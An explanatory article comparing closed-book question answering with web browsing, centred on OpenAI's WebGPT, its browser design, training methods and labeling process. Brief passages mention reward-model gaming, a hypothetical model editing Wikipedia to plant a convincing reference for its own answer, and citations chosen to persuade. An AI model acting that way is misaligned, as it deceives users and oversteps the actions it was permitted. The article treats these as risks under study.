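# WebGPT and the choice between web browsing and stored knowledge in language model question answering

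## Two ways a language model can answer a factual question

A language model is a computer program, built as a large neural network, that writes text piece by piece by estimating which piece is likely to come next. It can answer a factual question from what it learned in training, or it can search the web, read some pages and answer from those. OpenAI has gone back and forth between the two. In the 2021 paper *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and quote what it found. OpenAI released the first ChatGPT without browsing in November 2022 and later added web search.

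When a language model answers a question using only what it learned in training, researchers call this closed-book question answering, by analogy with exams that allow no notes. In browsing-augmented question answering, the model searches the web and reads pages it chooses before it answers.

### How facts get into a model, and what gets lost

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. During training, a developer hides a word in a piece of text, has the network predict it, and adjusts every weight a little to make the right word more likely. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) give the example "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom" in *REALM*. Grammar narrows the blank to a noun, but only a network that has learned something about Britain will give "pound" a high probability. Training stores such facts in the weights, without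 anyone entering them, because they improve the predictions. GPT-3 and its successors are trained to predict the next word instead of a hidden one, with much the same effect. The facts a model can produce from its weights, without looking anything up, are its parametric knowledge.

A language model has limited room to store knowledge in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gathers estimates that a model stores roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. For OLMo-2-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that comes to 8 to 16 gigabytes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 18 terabytes at four characters per token. Text is repetitive and compresses well, but the model must still discard most of the detail.

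Language models are most at risk of error on long-tail questions, which are about things that rarely appear in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not memorized it cannot work it out. They show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. A plausible but false statement of this kind is called a hallucination.

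Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because of how they are graded. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Guesses would do less harm if users could tell from the model's confidence how far to trust them. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time.

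A language model may be able to produce a fact from its parametric knowledge in one question format but not in another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether this knowledge works like a database with one row per fact by following the model OLMo-3-7B through its training. They probed 230 facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If each fact had a single row, a model that could produce it in one format should also produce it in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that allowed a test, the fact had not appeared in the other format by the time it should have. A wrong answer to one wording of a question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact altogether.

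A model's training data also ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that further training on new text can be impractical for large models and can damage their existing knowledge, so major updates are rare. The cutoff is also less sharply defined than a single date suggests. Pęzik and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the point where scores fell. Scores for xAI's Grok-4 fell in late 2024, in line with its declared cutoff of November 2024, although Grok-4's own output put it at November 2023. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff.

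No one can reliably say where a particular answer came from, either. Training blends the effects of billions of documents into the same weights, and developers often keep their data private. Tracing an answer is difficult even with full access to the data. Liu and colleagues' OLMoTrace system searches the complete training data of the OLMo models for word-for-word matches with an answer, but they warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer or as citations for it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) estimated which training texts pushed a model with 8 billion parameters towards a given fact. The most influential texts often did not state the fact. Many only strengthened general expectations, such as which names are common. This mismatch shrank as models grew.

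### Putting passages in front of the model

A model's context is the text it receives before it starts to answer, including the question, any earlier conversation, and anything else someone pastes in. This text changes the probabilities of the next words without changing the model's weights. For example, a model whose training ended in 2022 can name a governor who took office in 2023 if its context includes a news article about the inauguration.

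Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the pasting. A program fetches relevant passages for a question and gives them to the model before it answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words and attached a search component, the retriever, to a text-writing model. Their system and REALM rest on the same formula:

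$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, d)$$

P is a probability, the vertical bar means "given", d is one document, and Σ means adding up the product for every document. P(d | question) is the weight that the retriever gives to document d. The retriever turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, multiplies the question's list by each document's list entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that document's relevance score. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. P(answer | question, d) is the probability that the model writes this answer with the question and d in its context. In principle the sum covers the whole collection, but in practice it covers only the best-scoring documents (Lewis and colleagues trained with five or ten).

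Suppose someone asks in 2024 who governs Pennsylvania. The right answer is Josh Shapiro, who succeeded Tom Wolf in January 2023. The retriever finds a news report on Shapiro's inauguration and gives it a probability of 0.7, and an old profile of Wolf, which gets 0.3. With the news report in its context, the model answers "Shapiro" with probability 0.95 and "Wolf" with 0.02. With the old profile, it answers "Shapiro" with 0.10 and "Wolf" with 0.85. (All these numbers are invented.) Then:

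- P(Shapiro) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695
- P(Wolf) = 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.269

Other answers share the remaining 0.036. If the retriever instead prefers the old profile, 0.8 to 0.2, the probability of Shapiro falls to 0.27 and that of Wolf rises to 0.684. The answer is then wrong, even though the model reads exactly as well as before.

Lewis and colleagues tested whether a model's answers could be updated by changing the documents it searches. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and gave the same model a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the wrong year's copy, accuracy dropped to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Swapping the documents had updated the system without retraining. The weights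 still contribute something, because on one set of test questions the system got 11.8% right in cases where no passage it had fetched contained the answer.

### From a fixed step to browsing

Retrieval of this sort happens once, in the same way for every question. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with systems in which the model controls when, what and how to retrieve. A model that browses the web has this control. It writes a query, looks at the results, opens a link, may go back and try other words, and picks out passages to keep. WebGPT did this in a text-only browser connected to Microsoft's Bing search engine, and it quoted passages from web pages as references to support its answers. Current products work similarly. In Anthropic's *web search tool*, the model Claude determines when to search, receives the results, and can repeat the process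 several times within one request.

Searching repeatedly lets a model use the results of one query to write the next. Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, measured the effect on two sets of difficult searches. Letting a language model choose and revise the queries, with the same underlying retriever, improved the ranking of relevant documents by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the average time per query from 0.67 seconds to 107.4, and the model read about 764,000 tokens in the process. These were hard searches in fixed document collections, so the figures are weak evidence about a simple lookup on the web, but they show how quickly repeated searching and reading add up.

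### One question by both routes

Answering closed-book, from stored knowledge alone, takes very little computation, since the model only reads a short question and writes a short answer. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a cutoff of September 2022, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. It answered Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff but no longer in 2024. Asked for the 2026 coach of the football club NK Lokomotiva, the model named Bilić instead of Jelavić. Bilić does not appear in the record of the club's coaches, so the answer looks misremembered or invented, although gaps in the record could also explain the mismatch. The training text may not mention the mayor of a small village, in which case the best closed-book answer is "I don't know".

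A user cannot easily tell these failures apart from correct answers. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether existing checks based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency could pick out questions whose answers had changed since the cutoff. Across six models, the checks scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With a browser, the model might search for "governor of Pennsylvania 2024", open the state's website, quote the line that names Shapiro, and include the quote with its answer. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists web searches at $10 per 1,000 calls, or one cent each, plus the usual charge for the text the model reads. The user also has to wait for the search.

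Browsing involves more steps, so it can go wrong in more places. If a model's stored knowledge still has Wolf in office, it may search for his latest decisions and get pages about him. The page it finds may not have been updated since 2022, or someone may have written it to deceive. The model may also misread a good page and give the name of the lieutenant governor from the next line. Nakano and colleagues report that when WebGPT made things up, it had typically made a mistake in paraphrasing or combining its sources.

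The model may also fail to search because nothing in the question indicates that the answer has changed. In adaptive search, the model searches only when it judges that it needs to. This saves money, but how well it works depends on the model's judgment.

### How a model learns to browse

REALM and RAG can learn retrieval directly from the formula, because training can calculate how a small change in the retriever's weights would affect the probability of the right answer. That calculation is impossible through a commercial search engine, so Nakano and colleagues relied on human examples and judgments, which they used in four ways.

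Behavior cloning trains a model to copy recorded human actions or answers. People answer questions in the browser while software logs every command, and the model learns to issue the same command in the same situation. For a question about getting crows to bring gifts, the log might contain a search, a click on a result, a quotation and a return to the previous page. Copying teaches the model how to use the browser, but is unlikely to make it much better than the people it copies.

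A reward model is a second model that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. It learns from comparisons in which people see two answers to the same question and pick one, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. In WebGPT, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance.

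In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model attempts a question, a reward model scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, the model can learn to give answers that score well but that people don't like. To limit this, WebGPT's training subtracted a penalty from the score for behaving differently from the behavior-cloned version.

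In best-of-n, or rejection sampling, the model produces n answers and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires no extra training of the answering model, but it takes n times as much computing for every question. With n = 64, the model browses and writes 64 times to return one answer.

### Five points of comparison

Answering from the weights and answering from the web differ on five points:

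- Accuracy, or how often the answer is right. Browsing can fill gaps in memory, but it adds errors of its own in the query, the page and the reading.
- Freshness, or whether the answer is still true on the day of the question. Weights stop at the cutoff, while a search can reach a page from this morning, if the model runs one.
- Checkability, or whether a user can follow the answer back to a source. Only browsing supplies references, and Nakano and colleagues caution that a model may pick the ones that people find convincing over the ones that fairly reflect the evidence.
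- Cost and delay, where the closed-book answer wins easily.
- Exposure to bad sources. Training text contains falsehoods too, but someone who publishes a false page today can affect only a model that goes and reads it, at least until the next round of training.

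## What a model can answer from its weights alone

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Google researchers Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested how well a language model could answer ordinary questions without looking anything up. They started with T5, a family of Google models that had learned to fill gaps in a large collection of web text, and trained it further to produce answers when given questions. The question datasets came with web pages and encyclopedia articles that might contain the answers, but the researchers left these out, so a correct answer had to come from the weights.

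The questions came from three datasets. Natural Questions and WebQuestions consist of queries that people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA comes from the websites of quiz leagues. An answer counted as right only if it matched a listed answer exactly, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation.

Accuracy rose with model size on all three benchmarks. The smallest T5, with 220 million parameters, got 25.9% on Natural Questions and 29.1% on TriviaQA. The largest, with 11 billion, got 32.6% and 50.1%. The fifty-fold increase in size added 21 points on TriviaQA's quiz questions but fewer than 7 on the search queries in Natural Questions. Roberts and colleagues also trained the largest model further on Wikipedia sentences with a name or date blanked out, a technique from REALM. Its TriviaQA score rose to 60.5% with no added parameters, so the choice of training text mattered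 as well as size.

Exact matching understates these models' accuracy. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the scoring program had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were wrong. In one case the program rejected the full name of the actress Kate Mulgrew. Other questions, such as who holds a certain office, had no fixed answer. After correcting for such cases, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8%. Systems that look things up would also score higher under a fairer count, though probably by a smaller margin.

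### GPT-3 against the retrieval systems of 2020

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was tested on the same datasets later that year without any training on them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports 64.3% on TriviaQA when the prompt contained only the question, 68.0% when it also contained one solved example, and 71.2% with several. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 reached only 29.9%, even with several examples. The paper suggests that these questions may have tested the limits of GPT-3's capacity because they require detailed knowledge of Wikipedia.

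REALM and RAG, which fetch Wikipedia passages before answering, date from the same year. The table compares their scores, in percent, with those of the models that answered from their weights alone. The TriviaQA column uses that dataset's official Wikipedia test questions.

| System | Trained parameters | Fetches passages | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, largest | 11 billion | no | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
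| T5, with extra practice on names and dates | 11 billion | no | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-3, several examples | 175 billion | no | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| REALM | 330 million | yes | 40.4 | 40.7 | not tested |
| RAG | 626 million | yes | 44.5 | 45.2 | 68.0 |

On Natural Questions, REALM beat the largest T5 with about a thirtieth of the parameters, and RAG led GPT-3 by almost 15 points. GPT-3 came out ahead of RAG on TriviaQA, but it had 280 times as many parameters. (OpenAI later ran WebGPT on TriviaQA as well.)

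Comparing parameter counts somewhat favors the retrieval systems. RAG also needs its searchable copy of Wikipedia, which Lewis and colleagues describe as 15.3 billion stored numbers, more than T5 has parameters. The copy took up about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression. RAG's retriever had also been trained on examples showing which passages answer questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA. REALM's retriever was trained without such examples, and Guu and colleagues could run the whole system on one machine with a 12-gigabyte graphics processor. T5 had been trained on over 100,000 reading-comprehension questions that were not used to train REALM.

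These systems' scores show that in 2020 a small model with an encyclopedia could match or beat far larger models without one, although GPT-3, the largest of them, still scored slightly higher on quiz questions. All of these systems are now historical, so their scores are no guide to how current models perform.

### How often a fact has to appear

Quiz questions may suit a model's memory because many web pages mention the answers. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy depends on how many training documents bear on a question. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used a program to recognize names in 2.1 terabytes of text, and the resulting counts are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the documents matched to TriviaQA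 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

BLOOM-176B, an open model about the size of GPT-3, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. This suggests that the models did not do badly on those questions simply because questions about obscure things are harder. To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and trained a new model on what remained. The new model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. On questions that had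 lost only a few, the two models differed little, because the original had done badly on them too. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, which made the new model slightly worse overall, but that alone would not explain why it got worse mainly on the well-documented questions.

On questions about rare facts, meaning those in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people or a strong specialized system. An extrapolation this long is fragile (the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵), and it assumes that training data and methods stay the same as models grow.

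Adding more web text also looked unpromising. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that facts rare in one tended to be rare in the others. Retrieval helped more. When they gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search, accuracy improved regardless of how often the facts appeared, especially on rare facts.

### How much fits

A model also needs enough capacity to store the facts in its training data. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured that capacity in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

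They invented people with random details and trained models from scratch on the biographies. Because the details were random, a model could not infer them and had to memorize them. Each person had one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 employers. Apart from the name, one person therefore takes

$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}.$$

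Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of people from 10,000 to 10 million and model size from 1 million to 500 million parameters. They calculated how much a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct names and details. At best, the models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3.

That figure holds only when each fact appears about 1,000 times during training. At 100 appearances, capacity halves. It falls much further if most of the training text has nothing useful to memorize. The table shows what these conditions would mean for a model with 7 billion parameters, ignoring the capacity that names take up. For the top row, 7 billion × 2 = 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, and 14 billion ÷ 47.6 ≈ 294 million people.

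| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Bits in the whole model | People it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion | 294 million |
| Each fact 1,000 times, weights then rounded to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 4.9 billion | 103 million |
| Each fact 100 times | 1 | 7 billion | 147 million |
| Each fact 100 times, with seven parts junk to one part useful text | 0.05 | 350 million | 7 million |

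Rounding the weights to 8 bits, rather than 4, barely reduced how much knowledge the model could store. Junk text in the training data reduced that capacity twentyfold, but only twofold when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web page carries its domain name.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" estimates that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could in principle store at 2 bits per parameter. At the same rate, GPT-3 had room for 350 billion bits, 25 times as much, but it still missed 70% of the questions in Natural Questions. Lack of space therefore probably doesn't explain most of those misses. More likely, many of the facts appeared too rarely in GPT-3's training data, among too much other text.

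This estimate could be too high or too low. Allen-Zhu and Li tested only models with up to half a billion parameters, and their figure for Wikipedia and textbooks is an educated guess. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a later measurement by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give the 7-billion-parameter model a capacity of about 25 billion bits. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

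### Stored but out of reach

A model can also give a wrong answer even when the fact is in its weights. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, the model that generates text in RAG, had trouble both retaining details and answering questions about the details it had retained.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate failures to store a fact from failures to recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and had it continue, or replaced the last sentence with a question. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's eight attempts at either task were right. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, two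 might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the other two which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To pass, the model had to get all four right most of the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately. When they could first produce intermediate text, which developers call thinking, they still missed 11–12%.

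The gap between storing a fact and recalling it was widest for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. GPT-5 recalled more of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others, which suggests that the weights connect the two names in a fact in both directions.

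The definitions create part of this gap, because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two tasks but as recalled only after four out of four. They cannot explain all of it, since GPT-5 missed 17% of the facts it had stored even on the questions that followed the article's order.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts inside the network. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking for things like a person's spouse or a book's author, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier to judge whether an answer was correct from the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. For each question they calculated

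$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}.$$

If there is one right answer and it outscores three of four wrong ones, K is 0.75. Gekhman and colleagues found that the classifier's K was on average 40% higher than the K computed from the model's visible output probabilities, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-n sampling cannot help with these questions because the right answer never appears among the samples.

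Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on the language of the question. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one of their methods, the model considers where a fact comes from, translates the question into a language of its choice, answers in that language and translates the answer back, all without access to outside information.

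When Diskind and colleagues let models choose a language to reason in before answering, accuracy rose on general facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 languages tested. It went from 39.3% to 66.8% on Japanese questions and from 43.3% to 67.0% on Arabic ones, with a smaller gain on English questions, from 66.5% to 75.5%. Some of the improvement comes from the extra text the models write before answering, since reasoning in the question's original language raised accuracy by about 7 points on average, compared with 16 when the models chose the language. The gains were similar, 6 points and 15, on facts about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested. So a model may fail on a question in Japanese but, with the same weights, answer it correctly by reasoning in English.

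At least one of 13 attempts in different languages was right for 86.3% of the general questions, compared with 76.1% for 13 attempts in the original language. Some of those correct answers will be lucky guesses, and the system still has to pick the right answer from the 13. A majority vote across the languages was right for 72.3% of the questions.

### What a larger model would fix

Adding parameters mainly helps a model store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As it did, failed recall accounted for a growing share of the remaining errors. Scaling has raised average performance, but models still fail on rare and specialized knowledge, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

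The 2026 results suggest that the forecast of Kandpal and colleagues was too pessimistic, at least for moderately obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro stored nearly all the facts from the least-visited pages in the test, and it very probably has far fewer than 10¹⁸ parameters. But anything with a Wikipedia page is fairly prominent, so the results are little evidence about facts such as the opening hours of a village library, which may appear on one web page or none. Adding parameters also cannot supply a fact that was missing from the training text or that changed after the cutoff.

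Thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as stored but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of the facts the models had not stored. A model needs an outside source for the facts that thinking does not recover.

Retrieved text can help with both problems by supplying a missing fact or prompting the model to recall a stored one. Lewis and colleagues saw it prompt recall when RAG wrote about Hemingway. A retrieved document steered RAG towards the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but after the first word or so RAG no longer relied on any particular document. BART, given only the opening words, could complete the title from its own weights.

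Retrieval also changes how large a model needs to be. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites REALM and two later systems, RETRO and Atlas, as signs that a developer can move knowledge from a model's parameters to an external store during training. That would favor a smaller model with a good search tool over a larger one that has to memorize everything.

Calderon and colleagues argue that a model still needs knowledge in its weights to write fluently, answer quickly and connect facts from different contexts. The leading models in their study recalled 10–20% of the facts only with thinking, which takes extra computation. To use that computation well, a model has to detect when its immediate answer is unreliable, and it needs the same ability to decide when to search.

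## How WebGPT browsed and how it was trained

WebGPT browsed the web for every question, so it never had to decide whether a search was needed. It could write an answer only after quoting at least one passage from a web page. Nakano and colleagues left page retrieval to Microsoft's Bing, which already covered many up-to-date documents, and focused on teaching GPT-3 to use a search engine the way a person does.

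### Where the project came from

OpenAI had tried something similar years earlier. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) described a platform on which programs saw web pages much as a person does and acted through the keyboard and mouse. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later worked on WebGPT, said on the podcast Talk RL that the researchers wanted to give a program an instruction, such as finding the address of a building, and have it work out the answer from the pixels on the screen. He said it was "way too early", and OpenAI dropped the idea for a few years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities* quotes the 2017 paper's conclusion that "the gap between agents and humans remains large".

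GPT-3 made the idea worth another try because it worked on text, and a program can extract most of the information on a web page as text. Text extraction leaves out pages that rely heavily on images or scripts, but Schulman considered it good enough for browsing and reading.

When OpenAI's researchers started playing with GPT-3, they noticed how often it got facts wrong, so they decided to try having it look things up on the web. The first version answered quiz questions from TriviaQA, and according to Schulman, adding web search raised accuracy without much trouble. The team then moved on to questions that need a paragraph of explanation.

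Jacob Hilton, who led the project jointly with Nakano, Schulman and Suchir Balaji, also had a longer-term aim. Hilton's post *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* proposes building useful language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", as practice for making far more capable systems do what people want, and describes WebGPT as an early attempt. In an interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton said most of WebGPT's benefit was this practice. People can correct a model only if they can tell when it is wrong, and they often can't if GPT-3 gives them only an answer.

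Schulman did not expect search to replace stored knowledge. On Talk RL, he said retrieval would be useful at least for current events, and that trying to pack all human knowledge into a network's weights made little sense. But he also said that models that absorbed more facts seemed to get better at reasoning, and that he had seen no successful tiny model that looked everything up and used its weights only for reasoning.

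### One question, step by step

Nakano and colleagues illustrate the browser with the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" The model sees no screen. A program gives it a written summary of the browser's current state, the model replies with one command, and the program carries out the command and writes a new summary. In the example, the first four commands go as follows:

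1. The model searches for how to train crows to bring you gifts. The program sends the query to Bing and turns the results into a simple text page.
2. It clicks on a result called "Gifts From Crows", from a site named Outside My Window.
3. It quotes a sentence from that page about crows and their relatives being the only animals known to give gifts to humans. The program saves the sentence along with the page's title and domain name.
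4. It goes back to the search results.

The model started with 100 actions and now has 96. The next summary contains the following:

| Part of the summary | Contents after four actions |
|---|---|
| Question | The user's question in full |
| Quotes | The saved sentence, with the title and domain of its page |
| Past actions | The search, the click, the quotation and the return |
| Title | A line identifying the page as search results, with the query |
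| Scrollbar | How far down the page the visible text is |
| Text | The visible results, including a PetHelpful guide to making friends with crows |
| Actions left | 96 |

This summary is the model's only record of what it has done. Each step begins with a fresh context, so the model keeps only the sentence it quoted from Outside My Window and must reopen the page to see the rest. Quotes therefore also serve as the model's notes. The quoted sentence is about whether crows give gifts, not how to train them, so a model that stopped here would have little to base an answer on. It would do better to open the PetHelpful guide or search again.

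At every step the model can choose from a short list of commands:

| Command | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click | Opens the link with a given number |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the current page as a reference |
| Scroll down or up | Moves one, two or three steps |
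| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and asks for the answer |
| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without asking for an answer |

If the model writes anything else, the program ignores it but still deducts an action.

The program accepted a quotation only if it found the same words on the current page, ignoring capitalization and spacing. To save tokens, the model could give just the beginning and end of a passage, and the program filled in the middle. WebGPT therefore could not invent a quotation, but it could still misreport one in its answer.

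Browsing stops when the model ends it or reaches the limit on actions or on the total length of quotations. If the model has saved at least one quotation, the answering phase begins. The program shows the model only the question and the numbered quotations, each with its page title and domain, and the model writes its answer with the numbers as citations. It can no longer open a page to check the context of a passage. The procedure doesn't prevent the model from adding a fact from its weights that no quotation contains.

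### What the browser hid

The program removed all links to Reddit and Quora. Most of the training questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", so with Reddit available, the model could have found the original discussion and copied an answer from it. The program also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question, or with the dataset's reference answer if there was one, and showed an error message instead. This caught copies of the discussion on other sites, but it probably also blocked some legitimate pages that contained the question's wording.

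The rest of the web reached the model as plain text. The program stripped each page down to its main content, numbered the links, and replaced images with their alt text, if they had any. It also converted PDFs to text. For videos and other formats, it returned an error message.

WebGPT used the live web even during training, so its actions could in principle affect the outside world. Nakano and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that can fill in forms and edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Reinforcement learning would probably reward a model that happened to try this, even if no human demonstrator ever had. WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and its developers considered the risk very low. They added that developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models web access, including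 during training.

### The people behind the training data

GPT-3 needed further training to use this browser because it had not been trained on the commands. The researchers therefore collected demonstrations (recorded browsing sessions for behavior cloning) and comparisons (human judgments for the reward model).

The final dataset contained 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons. ELI5 supplied 92% of the questions for the demonstrations and 98% for the comparisons. The rest included quiz questions from TriviaQA, school science questions, and questions people wrote while trying out the model.

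A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrations and 3,600 hours of comparisons, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Ten freelancers hired through Upwork produced about a quarter of the data, and 46 people hired through Surge AI produced the rest. Most had a university degree. After a paid trial of a few hours, in which the researchers checked their work, OpenAI paid them by the hour. The five most productive contractors supplied about half of the data, so their habits and tastes considerably influenced WebGPT's training.

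Demonstrators worked in a graphical version of the browser with nearly the same information and commands as the model. They scrolled one step at a time, and the researchers merged repeated scrolls into a single command so that the model would learn to use fewer actions. Demonstrators did not need the list of past actions because, unlike the model, they could remember what they had done.

To compare two answers, labelers read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well supported and relevant each claim was. They did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several scales, and gave a final verdict on overall usefulness. For most of the project, the researchers required this full procedure only 10% of the time and otherwise asked for just the final verdict.

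In training they used only that verdict, and merged "much better" with "better". They tried using the more detailed ratings but got no significant improvement. Schulman said on Talk RL that this was frustrating, because a long process of careful reading yields one bit of information.

Two labelers who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. (The researchers counted a preference from one labeler and a tie from the other as half an agreement.) Labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. If every pair has one truly better answer and labelers make mistakes independently, two labelers who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84, so under these assumptions about one verdict in six is wrong.

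Schulman worried less about such noise than about errors that labelers share. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but a shared preference, for example for longer answers, can teach a model to be wordy. Agreement rates cannot reveal a shared bias, because labelers who have it agree with each other.

### Checking support instead of truth

The ELI5 questions cover science, history and current events, and the labelers often knew little about the topic. Nakano and colleagues asked them whether each claim was "supported", meaning that it was common knowledge or backed by a reliable reference. The labelers did not have to establish whether an answer was true, which would have required doing their own research.

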